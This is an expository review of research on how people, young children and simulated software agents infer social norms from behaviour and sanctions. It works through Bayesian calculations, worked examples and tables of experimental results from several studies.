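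P(N | A₁, A₂) ∝ P(N) × Σ P(D₁ | N) P(A₁ | D₁, N) × Σ P(D₂ | N) P(A₂ | D₂, N)

Each sum covers two cases, one where the person wants the outcome and one where they don't. Tan and Ong compared this *fully connected* model with two simpler theories of how norms work and two deliberately incomplete models. The last two columns give the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 would be perfect.

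| Model | What it assumes | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Norms change what people want, and also change what they do directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | Norms and desires both affect actions, but norms don't change desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desire only | Norms play no part | 0.944 | 0.772 |
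| Norm only | Desires play no part | 0.384 | 0.461 |

For each story, Tan and Ong split the participants into five groups. Four groups gave estimates used in the models, such as how likely the norm was to exist and how likely Bailey would be to return the tray with or without wanting to. The fifth group, of about 50 people, judged how likely the norm and the desires were, given what the characters did. Tan and Ong tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's judgements from the other groups' answers.

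People's judgements about how norms affect desires and actions favoured the fully connected model. They thought that a norm would make the actor more likely to want to comply, which the joint-effect model rules out. They also thought it would make compliance more likely whether or not the actor wanted to comply, which desire mediation rules out. The litter judgements also count against desire mediation. Under that model, Avery's littering is explained mainly by a wish to litter, so the norm remains more probable than participants thought it was.

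The tray judgements are harder to interpret because the desire-only model fitted them as well as the fully connected one. These correlations are therefore weak evidence that people were reasoning about a separate norm. Tan and Ong suspect that participants differed too much in how they thought about norms to identify one model from their average judgements.

Many participants were also certain from the start that the norm existed, so seeing someone comply could hardly make them more confident. Tan and Ong recommend using a more alien setting in future experiments. Each story has only one actor, so the experiment also can't show whether people give more weight to three drivers who each stop once than to one driver who stops three times.

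Small children seem to need even less evidence than the calculation at the crossing suggests. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested 48 three-year-olds in Germany. Each child saw an adult do four odd things, such as using a piece of wood to push an object forward. Some children saw the adult do this for their benefit, with eye contact and a "Look!". Others saw a stranger at the next table do it on purpose, or do it by accident and say "Oops!". A puppet that had been asleep then got much the same result in a different way, and the researchers recorded whether the child objected.

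A second experiment, with another 48 children, used junk from a rubbish bag so that nothing suggested the objects had a proper use. The table shows the average number of times a child objected, out of a possible four.

| | Shown to the child | Stranger, on purpose | Stranger, by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Second experiment (junk) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

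The children objected significantly less after accidents, so they had ruled out error before inferring a norm. But they didn't need teaching or repetition, and they held the puppet to a rule the adult had never had in mind. Schmidt and colleagues don't think children treat every deliberate action this way. The actions in the experiment had no obvious purpose that could explain them.

The effect is also modest. Even in the condition with the most objections, children let the puppet carry on more often than not, perhaps out of shyness. The researchers also counted remarks such as "Not like this!" along with ones containing words like "should", so some of the objections may not reflect a general rule. Still, the children behaved as though norms were common. With a prior of 50% instead of 5%, a single stop at the crossing would make the norm 95% probable if error were the only other explanation.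 A high prior helps a child learn real norms quickly, but it also leads the child to infer some that don't exist.

### Can behaviour alone settle the question?

All the calculations above assume noisy rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't infer people's preferences without some assumption about how rational they are, however much of their behaviour the observer sees.

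They start with a case that favours the observer, who already knows the person's whole policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The observer only has to divide this policy into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. The two together have to reproduce her behaviour, so p(R) = π.

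The difficulty is that every reward function passes this test with some planner. The proof takes one line, since a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π will do. For the driver at the crossing, all of these fit perfectly:

- She wants to get to work and plans the trip reasonably well.
- She wants nothing at all, and her planner makes her drive like this regardless.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and she always succeeds.
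- She hates everything she does, and she unfailingly picks the action she will hate most.

Norms add to the problem because they give the observer a third possible explanation for the same policy. A driver might stop for pedestrians because of a norm, a fondness for stopping, or a compulsive habit of braking near them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, so the usual preference for simplicity doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Once a program can generate the driver's behaviour, it needs only a few more symbols to add that she wants nothing. A sensible explanation has to include a lot of detail about her biases, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both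 the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also produces another of almost the same length, in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

The claim about detail is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. A sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the driver's behaviour, because human behaviour is complicated. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, but that difference wouldn't help much. If every extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, one that is three bits longer starts out one-eighth as probable, and no later observation can widen the gap because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

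How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. A car that only has to predict whether other drivers will stop can do so without knowing why they stop, but a machine meant to help a driver needs to know the reason. If she brakes out of an irrational fear, she might welcome help overcoming it, but if she is following a norm, the same help would get her into trouble with her neighbours. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine acting on a reward function that merely fits a person's behaviour can't rule out doing very badly by her real one.

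### What the observer can add

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, not beliefs about social norms.

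Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the possibility that the driver always does what she hates most. But it treats mistakes as random, and real mistakes often follow a pattern. For example, a nervous driver might stop every time because she overestimates the chance that people on the kerb will step out. An observer who allows only for random error would calculate that three such stops had a chance of about 1 in 9,400 without a norm, and would wrongly become almost certain that there is one.

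An accurate model of the driver's nervousness would be better. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a known bias even makes inference easier. Two rewards lie near a dangerous hole, and a rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell from her choice which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Similarly, a stop at the crossing by a driver known to be impatient should be much better evidence of a norm than a stop by a nervous one.

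Watching more people helps rule out quirks that differ from person to person, but it does little about those most people share. If 90% of drivers were courteous by nature, or nervous, each new driver who stopped would multiply the odds that the norm exists by only 1.1, and three would multiply them by about 1.35. Many of the biases psychologists have documented are common enough to make this a serious worry.

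Observing the same person in other situations is often more useful than observing more people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to lose so that Bob will like her, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he has the better cards. Her call fits both explanations, but seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help to tell them apart.

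For the driver, the best test might be a trip to a neighbouring town where nobody stops. If she stops out of courtesy or nerves, she would still stop there, but if she follows a norm only because others do, she should start driving on. Compliance does seem to depend on what other people do. In another of Gächter and colleagues' experiments, 77% of participants who repeated the traffic light task alone waited at the light, compared with 55% of those who saw six other people jump it.

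Armstrong and Mindermann also have an answer to this. A person's policy already covers every town, so an observer could insist that she has a taste for stopping that ends at the town boundary. Rejecting this taste because it is very strange means relying on an assumption about what people want. The assumption seems reasonable, and an observer who refused to make it could hardly learn anything about anyone.

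Sanctions are a different kind of evidence because they come from people other than the one who complied or didn't. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can learn the rules of simulated communities, treats compliance as a way to narrow down the possible norms and sanctions as direct evidence of what a community forbids. Suppose bystanders rebuke 20% of drivers who fail to stop if there is a norm, but only 2% if there isn't. A failure to stop divides the odds that the norm exists by eight, and a rebuke then multiplies them by ten, so the norm ends up slightly more probable than it was before the driver failed to stop.

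The observer has to interpret a rebuke like any other behaviour. Darcy may object to Avery's litter because of a norm or because she can't stand mess, which is why Tan and Ong gave the judge a desire too. One angry bystander is therefore as ambiguous as one courteous driver, and a norm becomes the better explanation only when several people with nothing at stake object. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines behaviour as normative when an established pattern of sanctions, one that isn't specific to particular individuals, encourages it or discourages the alternative. Under that definition, an established pattern of such rebukes would itself make not littering normative, as well as being evidence of the norm. On Malle and colleagues' definition, the rebukes would show that people demand compliance, but the observer would still have to check that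 enough of them comply.

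## How are rules found by comparing actions with alternatives?

The observer at the crossing already had a rule in mind and only had to judge how probable it was, but a newcomer to a town also has to come up with the possible rules. The newcomer can look at what people were doing just before somebody rebuked them, or compare the routes people took with the routes they could have taken. Computer scientists have tried both methods, mostly on simulated societies of software agents.

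### Working backwards from a rebuke

Between 2010 and 2013, Savarimuthu and colleagues developed methods that start from sanctions. The setting in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* is a simulated park, where agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few of them object to litter and may shout at anyone who drops it. The observer can recognise a shout as a sanction but doesn't know what it is for. It proceeds as follows:

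1. Record what nearby agents do.
2. Whenever one agent rebukes another, save the last few things that happened before the rebuke.
3. Count how often each action, and each sequence of actions, appears in these saved records.
4. Keep those that appear in a large enough share of the records, say half, as candidate prohibitions.
5. Ask another agent whether each candidate really is a norm.

In a worked example with ten rebukes, eating and littering each preceded all ten, and walking preceded four. Eating and littering are therefore both candidates for the offence, as is the combination of the two in either order. Littering is the real offence, but everyone who littered had also eaten, so no amount of counting can rule out eating, and the observer has to ask what the offence was.

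According to the manuscript, an observer who tried to learn the local norms by asking at the start could face a very long list, and a stranger might lie. An observer who has already narrowed the possibilities to a few candidate norms can ask a precise question. Learning this way still depends heavily on who can answer. In one simulation of 100 agents, only four punished litterers. All the agents had identified the norm by round 7 when they could check a candidate with anyone who knew it, but this took until round 91 when they could ask only the punishers, so much of the fast learning came from word of mouth.

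Obligations are harder to find this way because the offence is a failure to act. Suppose a customer orders, eats, pays and leaves, and the waiter shouts at him. The record doesn't show the missing tip or any of the countless other things he didn't do. Savarimuthu and colleagues use a separate algorithm for obligations, which compares rebuked customers with the rest. It first finds what the rebuked customers all did, such as paying and then leaving. It then finds customers who also paid and left but weren't rebuked, and checks what else they did. If they all tipped between paying and leaving, tipping becomes a candidate obligation.

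Neither algorithm can learn a norm that nearly everyone follows, because there are hardly any rebukes to learn from. The agents in the park also discard a norm they have learned if they stop seeing sanctions. That is sensible if the punishers have left, but the sanctions may also have stopped because everybody now accepts the norm. In that case, an agent that discards the norm may start littering, get shouted at and have to learn it again.

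### Comparing what people did with what they could have done

In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi instead infer norms from compliant behaviour. Their method doesn't need sanctions, but it requires knowing which plans are available.

It gets these from a *hierarchical task network*, a library of ways to break large tasks into smaller ones. For example, someone can travel to another city by train or by plane. Flying consists of buying a ticket, getting to the airport and taking the flight, and there are several ways to get to the airport. A planner keeps breaking tasks down until only basic actions are left. Goal recognition works in reverse, from actions back to the larger task, much as a reader uses grammar to work out a sentence's structure from its words.

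Each candidate norm requires or forbids something during a particular task, such as passing through London while travelling. The list of possible obligations starts with everything, and the list of possible prohibitions starts empty. For each trip, the observer then does the following:

1. Infer the traveller's goal and plan.
2. Generate every other plan with the same starting point and goal.
3. Remove anything the traveller left out from the possible obligations.
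4. Add anything that appears only in the other plans to the possible prohibitions.
5. Remove anything that any traveller has ever done from the possible prohibitions.

In a hypothetical town, three equally quick routes lead from the houses to the factory. One goes over a bridge and past a toll booth, one goes through a tunnel and past the same booth, and one goes along School Street. The table shows what an observer would conclude after watching three drivers in turn.

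| Route taken | Possible prohibitions so far | Possible obligations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Tunnel, School Street | Bridge, toll booth |
| Tunnel | School Street | Toll booth |
| School Street | None | None |

After two trips, the method has found one place that drivers avoided but could have gone to, and one that they passed but could have avoided. Strictly, the houses and the factory would also stay on the list of obligations, because every trip includes them. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that some of their "obligations" are just things people have no choice about, and leave filtering these out to future work.

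The third driver shows how fragile the basic method is. One violation removes both norms, and they can never come back. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore propose an extension that counts the evidence for and against each norm and accepts the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Suppose that five drivers take the bridge, four take the tunnel and one takes School Street:

| Candidate norm | For | Against | Ratio |
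|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use School Street | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Pass the toll booth | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Don't use the tunnel | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Don't use the bridge | 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a threshold of 3, the method accepts the first two norms despite the violation. With a threshold of 1, it would also ban the tunnel, which four drivers in ten use. The right threshold presumably depends on how often people break norms, which a newcomer doesn't know. (The published pseudocode never increases the count against an obligation. This looks like a slip, so the table follows the description in the text.)

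Oren and Meneguzzi report an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, with norms such as driving on the correct side and avoiding certain areas. The method identified the norms when every driver complied, but it also produced many false obligations when it had data from only a few trips. They give no figures.

Lazzarin (2013), in *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, a master's thesis that Oren supervised, does give some. Lazzarin simulated a network of 16 junctions with 30 permitted one-way roads and 5 forbidden ones, chosen at random for each run. Three drivers travelled around it without ever using a forbidden road. The observer didn't always see every move:

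| How often the observer saw each driver | Forbidden roads correctly identified, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| After every move | Nearly always 5 |
| After every 2 moves | 3.7 on average |
| After every 3 moves | 1.4 on average |
| After every 4 moves | Usually 0 or 1 |

Gaps in the observations cause so many errors because the observer has to guess what happened in between. If it sees a driver at junction 9 and then at junction 11, the driver may have gone through junction 10 or junction 13, and the observer picks one at random. If its guess includes a forbidden road, the observer adds that road to the permitted list, where it stays for the rest of the run.

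Even with a full view, the observer sometimes wrongly flagged one or two permitted roads, nearly always the same ones. These roads were so inconvenient that drivers who knew the network never used them.

Lazzarin also tested a version of the sanction-based method, with drivers who ignored the prohibitions when planning half of their trips. It marked almost 30% of the roads as forbidden and made nearly 11 mistakes per run. The drivers behaved differently in the two tests, so the results don't show that comparing plans is better in general. Lazzarin also left out the step in which the observer asks other agents, which the original method uses to rule out false suspects.

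### Putting odds on each rule

In 2016, Oren, Meneguzzi and Savarimuthu joined forces with Stephen Cranefield to use both kinds of evidence at once. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, represent the world as a map of places and consider six forms of norm, which they write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In the invented town, they would look like this:

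| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Eventually visit a place | Pass the toll booth at some point |
| Never visit a place | Never use School Street |
| After one place, go straight to another | From the houses, go straight to the bridge |
| After one place, don't go straight to another | From the houses, don't go straight to School Street |
| After one place, eventually visit another | After the tunnel, pass the toll booth at some point |
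| After one place, never visit another | After the toll booth, never use School Street |

The observer compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. As at the crossing, each observation multiplies the odds of a norm by the observation's probability with the norm divided by its probability without it. Each candidate has its own odds, which is convenient because candidate norms can overlap. Dividing 100% of the probability among them would require assuming that only one could be true.

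To calculate the probability of a route, Cranefield and colleagues assume that a traveller first decides whether to comply. With probability *c*, the traveller picks at random from the routes that respect the norm. Otherwise, the traveller picks at random from all the routes. In most of the experiments, *c* was 0.99. If School Street is forbidden, the probability that a driver takes the bridge is therefore

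0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.498

Without any norms, the probability of each route is 1/3. So each trip over the bridge multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 1.5, and each trip along School Street divides them by 100.

Rebukes are separate evidence that also changes the odds. In the experiments, other agents noticed 99% of violations and punished 99% of those they noticed. At every step, there was also a 1% chance of a punishment unrelated to norms, perhaps out of malice. At these rates, a rebuke straight after a trip into School Street is 98 times as likely if the norm exists as if it doesn't. The table combines both kinds of evidence.

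| What the observer sees | Odds of "never use School Street" |
|---|---|
| A driver takes the bridge or the tunnel, and nobody objects | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| A driver takes School Street and gets a rebuke | Multiplied by 0.98 |
| A driver takes School Street, and nobody objects | Divided by about 5,000 |

Because the observer assumes that punishment is nearly certain, an unpunished violation almost rules out the norm, while a punished one hardly changes the observer's belief in it. Real bystanders often keep quiet, so an observer who made the same assumption in a real town would soon reject norms that exist.

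The calculation also treats the three routes as equally attractive. Cranefield and colleagues did the same in their experiments, but their formula can weight plans differently, and they suggest giving cheaper plans more weight. This would make a big difference. The next table shows how strong the evidence from one trip over the bridge is, depending on how many drivers would use School Street without a norm. The remaining drivers split evenly between the bridge and the tunnel.

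| Drivers who would otherwise use School Street | Odds after one trip over the bridge |
|---|---|
| 5% | Multiplied by 1.05 |
| 33% | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| 80% | Multiplied by 5 |

Avoiding School Street is good evidence of a norm only if drivers would otherwise want to use it, as with the empty pavement beside a traffic queue. Weighting the evidence this way would also have helped with the inconvenient roads that Lazzarin's observer mistook for forbidden ones.

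### How well the odds method did

Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on a random map of 35 places and repeated each experiment 50 times. The learner watched other agents, adopted the candidate norms with the highest odds, and then made its own plans. The researchers scored its behaviour instead of its list of rules, because different rules can have the same effect. They measured *precision*, the share of the learner's plans that complied with the real norms, and *recall*, the share of all compliant plans that the learner recognised as allowed.

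They also ran the two older methods on the same kind of data. The table gives precision and then recall after 20 observations, with sanctions visible.

| Chance that an agent ignores the norms | Odds method | Sanction mining | Plan comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 62%, 81% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

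The odds method did much better at every level of compliance. It even learned something from agents who ignored the norms, because their sanctions still showed what the norms were.

But these results need some caution, because the real norms all came from the six forms that the odds method considers, and the simulated agents chose their plans by the procedure that the method assumes. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in the forms of norm, but argue that the comparison is valid because it scores behaviour. They also used a threshold of 0.5, which is low enough that plan comparison bans many places that people do visit. In Lazzarin's simulation, where nobody broke the norms and the observer saw hundreds of moves, plan comparison found nearly every forbidden road.

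Cranefield and colleagues say the older methods failed because they inferred many more norms than the odds method and so ruled out almost everything. Their figures support this for plan comparison, which inferred 25–27 norms after 20 observations, compared with about 18 for the odds method. Sanction mining inferred only 8–17, so its problem must have been which norms it inferred rather than how many.

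The odds method's precision is also modest, since about a third of the learner's plans still broke a norm. When 1% of agents ignored the norms, precision rose only from 63% after one observation to 65% after 20, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. The learner therefore learned a lot from watching about what it was allowed to do, but very little about what it wasn't.

### When several rules fit the same evidence

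In the invented town, "never use School Street" and "pass the toll booth" allow the same two routes to the factory. At least six other candidate rules, such as "from the houses, don't go straight to School Street" and "after School Street, never go to the factory", also allow exactly those two. The routes alone will support all of these rules equally, however many trips to the factory the observer watches.

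Cranefield and colleagues give an even simpler case. A traveller going from *a* to *d* has to pass through either *b* or *c*, so a rule against going to *b* after *a* has the same effect as a rule that requires going to *c* after *a*.

For someone who only wants to drive to the factory without offending anyone, it doesn't matter which rule is correct. It starts to matter when the destination or the map changes. If the town builds a second bridge without a toll booth, only one of the rules lets drivers use it.

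People with other goals can help settle the question. Suppose some drivers are going to a hospital, which they can reach by a ring road that passes neither School Street nor the toll booth. If they use it freely, a general obligation to pass the toll booth becomes very unlikely, but a prohibition on School Street remains possible. This inference again relies on the shared-norm assumption, here that drivers going to the hospital are subject to the same norms as drivers going to the factory.

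The timing of rebukes can also help tell rules apart. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, a driver breaks the School Street rule on entering the street, but breaks the toll-booth rule only on reaching the factory without having passed the booth. So an angry resident in School Street is evidence for the prohibition, and an angry guard at the factory gate is evidence for the obligation. Timing can't separate the two rules about *b* and *c*, because a traveller who goes from *a* to *b* breaks both at the same moment. To distinguish those, the observer would have to wait for the map to change or ask somebody.

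### Unknown plans and too many candidates

To compare an action with its alternatives, an observer must know what the alternatives were. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that everyone shares the same library of plans and that the observer knows it. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that the observer could work out the possible plans from public information such as bus timetables or, failing that, assume that other agents are like itself. That last assumption could easily lead to mistakes. For example, if a low bridge crosses School Street, lorry drivers will never use the street, and an observer who drives a small car may conclude that there is a norm against lorries.

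A real prohibition can also lead an observer to infer a false one. If the only roads to a square are forbidden, nobody will visit the square, so it will look forbidden as well. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this mistake harmless, since someone who obeys the real norms couldn't get there anyway. But it would matter if the town opened a new road to the square.

The number of candidates is a harder problem. On a map of 35 places, the six forms produce over 2,400 possible norms, not counting those about going straight from one place to the next. A computer can easily keep odds for all of these, but a town usually has several norms at once, and 2,400 norms make almost three million pairs. Conditions such as the time of day or the type of vehicle would multiply the number again. Cranefield and colleagues avoid this by considering one norm at a time and leave sets of norms for later work. They also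 judge that Oren and Meneguzzi's counting extension needs too much memory for any domain of a reasonable size.

Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) sampled from the possible norms instead of listing them all. A sampler of this kind generally starts with a candidate norm, makes a small random change to it, and compares how well the old and new versions explain the observations. It usually moves to the better version but occasionally accepts a worse one, so that it doesn't get stuck. Over many steps, it spends most of its time on the most probable norms. Sampling can show the observer that several rules fit equally well, but it doesn't make them easier to tell apart.

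Better programming may not remove the difficulty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reviews about 35 approaches to norm identification, cites a result by Dell'Anna and colleagues on norms that have a condition and a deadline. They proved that finding even one such norm that correctly sorts a set of recorded behaviour into compliant and non-compliant is NP-complete, so no known method can guarantee an answer in a reasonable time for every large problem. Approximate methods such as sampling can still do well on practical problems.

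In the review, Alcaraz describes observation as safer than trial and error, in which a newcomer discovers norms by breaking them, but notes that observers may struggle to find prohibitions when everyone complies. Comparing plans directly addresses that problem. It helps less with separating a group's norms from its members' personal rules, which Alcaraz thinks is especially important when the agents are people. Several methods in the review make this distinction by comparing agents with one another, but Alcaraz considers it an open problem to do so by observing a single agent.

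Most of the evidence for the methods in this section comes from small simulated worlds, but the Bayesian approach has been tested at least once on real events. Alcaraz reports that Murali and colleagues adapted it to records of how pairs of countries acted towards each other. A model that combined norms with probabilities explained the events better than one that used only probabilities.

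## How does a newcomer learn the norms of a group?

A newcomer to a group has to act before they have finished learning its norms. According to Kelly and colleagues, a newcomer needs to find out what the norms are, whom each one applies to and when, and what happens to people who break them. Cranefield and colleagues' learner could do part of this, but in their experiments it treated every route as equally attractive, so it couldn't use the most informative fact about the driver at the crossing, that she gave something up by stopping.

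*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a learner that infers a group's norms by watching its members. The learner knows what the other agents want, so when an agent passes up something it wants, the learner treats this as evidence of a norm. It also assumes that everyone follows the same norms, which lets it combine evidence from all the agents it watches. Tan and Ong had earlier treated norms as shared constraints to model how people judge two everyday scenarios. Oldenburg and Tan's agents watch each other for hundreds of steps and must follow the norms they infer.

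### Adding norms to a game

In Oldenburg and Tan's simulated world, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and an orchard stripped bare hardly recovers. A river gets dirtier over time, which slows the apples' growth unless an agent cleans it. Each agent has its own marked territory, but the others can enter it. Each agent also looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

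The standard mathematical description of such a world is a *Markov game*. Several agents act at each step, their actions and the current state determine how likely each next state is, and each agent has its own reward function. A *norm-augmented Markov game* adds norms. A norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history, meaning the states it has been in and what it did there, and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it broke the norm. Each agent has a prior probability for every candidate norm and a cost C(ν), which is how much it minds breaking that norm. Its reward becomes

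reward − Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(history)

where P(ν) is how probable the agent currently considers the norm, and the sum covers all the candidates. Suppose breaking a norm costs 1 point. An agent that is 60% sure a norm forbids eating a particular apple expects to lose 0.6 points by eating it, so the apple is still worth about 0.4.

Strictly, P(ν) is the probability that the agents, taken together, will comply with ν at least a certain proportion of the time. This definition of a norm requires less than Bicchieri's or Malle and colleagues', because nobody has to expect or demand compliance, so slowing down for a sharp bend would count as a norm.

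Oldenburg and Tan write the norms as logical rules of two kinds:

- **Prohibition:** an action, and a condition that the action mustn't bring about. To protect the orchard, the action is moving to a square, and the condition is that the square holds an apple with fewer than, say, three others around it.
- **Obligation:** a trigger, a result to achieve and a deadline. For the river, the trigger is that the agent looks like a cleaner and the river is more than 30% polluted. The result is that this agent has cleaned the river, and the deadline is 20 steps later.

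The trigger can depend on an agent's appearance, so all the agents can share the river norm even though it requires only cleaners to act.

### How the agents plan and learn

An agent normally plans to collect as many apples as it can, taking into account the penalty for breaking prohibitions but ignoring obligations. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to planning how to fulfil it without breaking any prohibitions. If several obligations are active, it deals with them in the order they arose. This keeps the planning manageable, but it makes the agents short-sighted. For example, a cleaner won't stay near a river that is 29% polluted, because the obligation hasn't been triggered yet.

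To learn norms, an agent assumes that the others plan as it does and know the norms for certain. It works out how valuable each action would be to them if a given norm were in force, then uses noisy rationality to turn these values into probabilities that they will take each action.

In a simplified example, an agent can either eat the last apple in an orchard or walk past it, and nothing that happens afterwards matters. Without a norm against eating the apple, eating it is worth 1 point. With the norm, eating it is worth 0, because breaking the norm subtracts 1 point. Walking past is worth 0 either way.

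P(walk past | no norm) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.27

P(walk past | norm) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(0)) = 0.50

Each time an agent walks past, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 1.9. Ten such refusals raise the probability from 5%, the prior that Oldenburg and Tan used, to 96%. If the learner assumes that all agents share the same norms, ten refusals by one agent count as much as one refusal by each of ten agents. A learner that treated every agent's rules as separate would need ten refusals from each agent to be as confident about that agent's rules.

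The researchers gave the learner a list of 68 candidate norms, which can form about 300 billion billion sets. No computer could update the probability of every set, so the learner uses a *mean-field approximation*. Like Cranefield and colleagues' learner, it keeps a separate probability for each norm and updates it as if that norm were the only one. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) also relies on shared norms and on behaviour that seems to bring the agent no benefit, but it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so one norm's probability can rise only if others fall.

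The agents also need a way to act while they are unsure of the norms. In principle, the reward formula accounts for this by weighting the penalty for breaking each norm by that norm's probability, but planning this way over so many possible sets of norms is too hard. Oldenburg and Tan tried two simpler approaches. With *thresholding*, an agent follows every norm it considers at least 95% probable. With *sampling*, it draws a random set of norms, including each with the probability it currently assigns to that norm, follows them for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again. Sampling makes an agent's behaviour less steady than thresholding does, but leads it to try out norms it doubts.

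### What the newcomer learned

In the first experiment, a newcomer using thresholding joined three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of up to five norms, including the orchard and river norms above. The table gives the newcomer's average precision (the share of the norms it accepted that were real) and recall (the share of the real norms it accepted).

| Norms in force | Precision and recall after 75 steps | Precision and recall after 300 steps |
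|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15%, 9% | 6%, 57% |
| 2 | 19%, 27% | 12%, 82% |
| 3 | 24%, 37% | 18%, 83% |
| 4 | 35%, 36% | 22%, 83% |
| 5 | 47%, 25% | 32%, 83% |

The newcomer found most of the real norms quickly, but it also accepted many that didn't exist. Judging by the final figures, it accepted about four real norms and nine false ones when five norms were in force. With only one in force, it still accepted around nine false ones. So precision is higher in the bottom row mainly because there were more real norms to find. Precision got worse as the newcomer watched for longer.

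Some of the false norms do little harm. A cleaner who always acts when the river is 30% polluted also complies with a rule to act at 40%, and the newcomer tended to accept overlapping rules like these. The mean-field approximation prevents the newcomer from considering the norms jointly, so it cannot recognise that the 40% rule explains no additional behaviour once it has accepted the 30% rule.

Other mistaken norms could do damage. The newcomer sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. If it did get that dirty, an agent that obeyed this rule would stand still just when the river most needed cleaning. Schmidt and colleagues' three-year-olds also inferred norms that nobody had, but they had at least seen a deliberate action.

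The newcomer also missed a norm that the others found hard to follow. Farmers had to pay cleaners in apples, which meant chasing the cleaners around the map. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 40%, because it took the farmers' failed attempts as evidence that there was no such obligation.

When the experienced agents followed all five norms, the group collected more apples than when they followed none, and far fewer orchards dried up. The cleaning obligations seem to have helped most. Leaving apples in sparse orchards made little difference, perhaps because the agents gave up about as much as they gained.

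These tests favoured the learner in important ways. It could see everything the others did, had a good model of how they planned, and had all the real norms on its list. Every agent also valued apples equally, so the experiment hardly tested whether the learner could separate norms from differences in taste. *Reading the Room* (2026), which is about newcomers built from language models, argues that a newcomer needs some built-in assumption about the form norms take. The list of 68 is a very strong assumption of this kind.

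### A learner that relies on punishment

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, describe agents that learn norms from sanctions, which everyone can see. The agents have no list of candidate norms and no model of what the others want.

In the games, agents can zap each other. The first zap freezes the victim for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards takes 10 points from it. Whenever an agent has another in range, a public record shows whether it zapped them. Zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval, as if every driver within earshot who doesn't honk were approving.

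Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts from the scene whether the group would punish the agent in view. The agent doing the learning gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty for zapping when it doesn't. The bonus represents a desire to punish the same things as everyone else. Otherwise, the agents learn by *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning they try actions and gradually favour those that earn reward, without using a model of the world to plan ahead.

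In one game, agents plant berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster when there is more of it. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but half of the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier came closer to planting a single colour than groups without it, and earned more. They also did better in a second game, where agents had to agree which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The agents didn't zap each other any less, so the improvement must have come from when and whom they zapped.

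The classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears first, so some groups settled on blue berries, which were nobody's favourite. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might produce only harmful or very unfair norms.

The method may also have trouble retaining norms that work. When the researchers let the classifier keep learning throughout the pollution game, the agents' earnings rose quickly and then fell. The researchers couldn't establish why, but the classifier may have lost its ability to judge behaviour that punishment had made rare. In their main experiments, they avoided the problem by stopping the classifier's training early.

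| | Oldenburg and Tan | Vinitsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What agents do, compared with what they want | Who punishes whom, and when |
| Supplied in advance | A model of the world and of the other agents, and 68 candidate norms | Which events count as sanctions |
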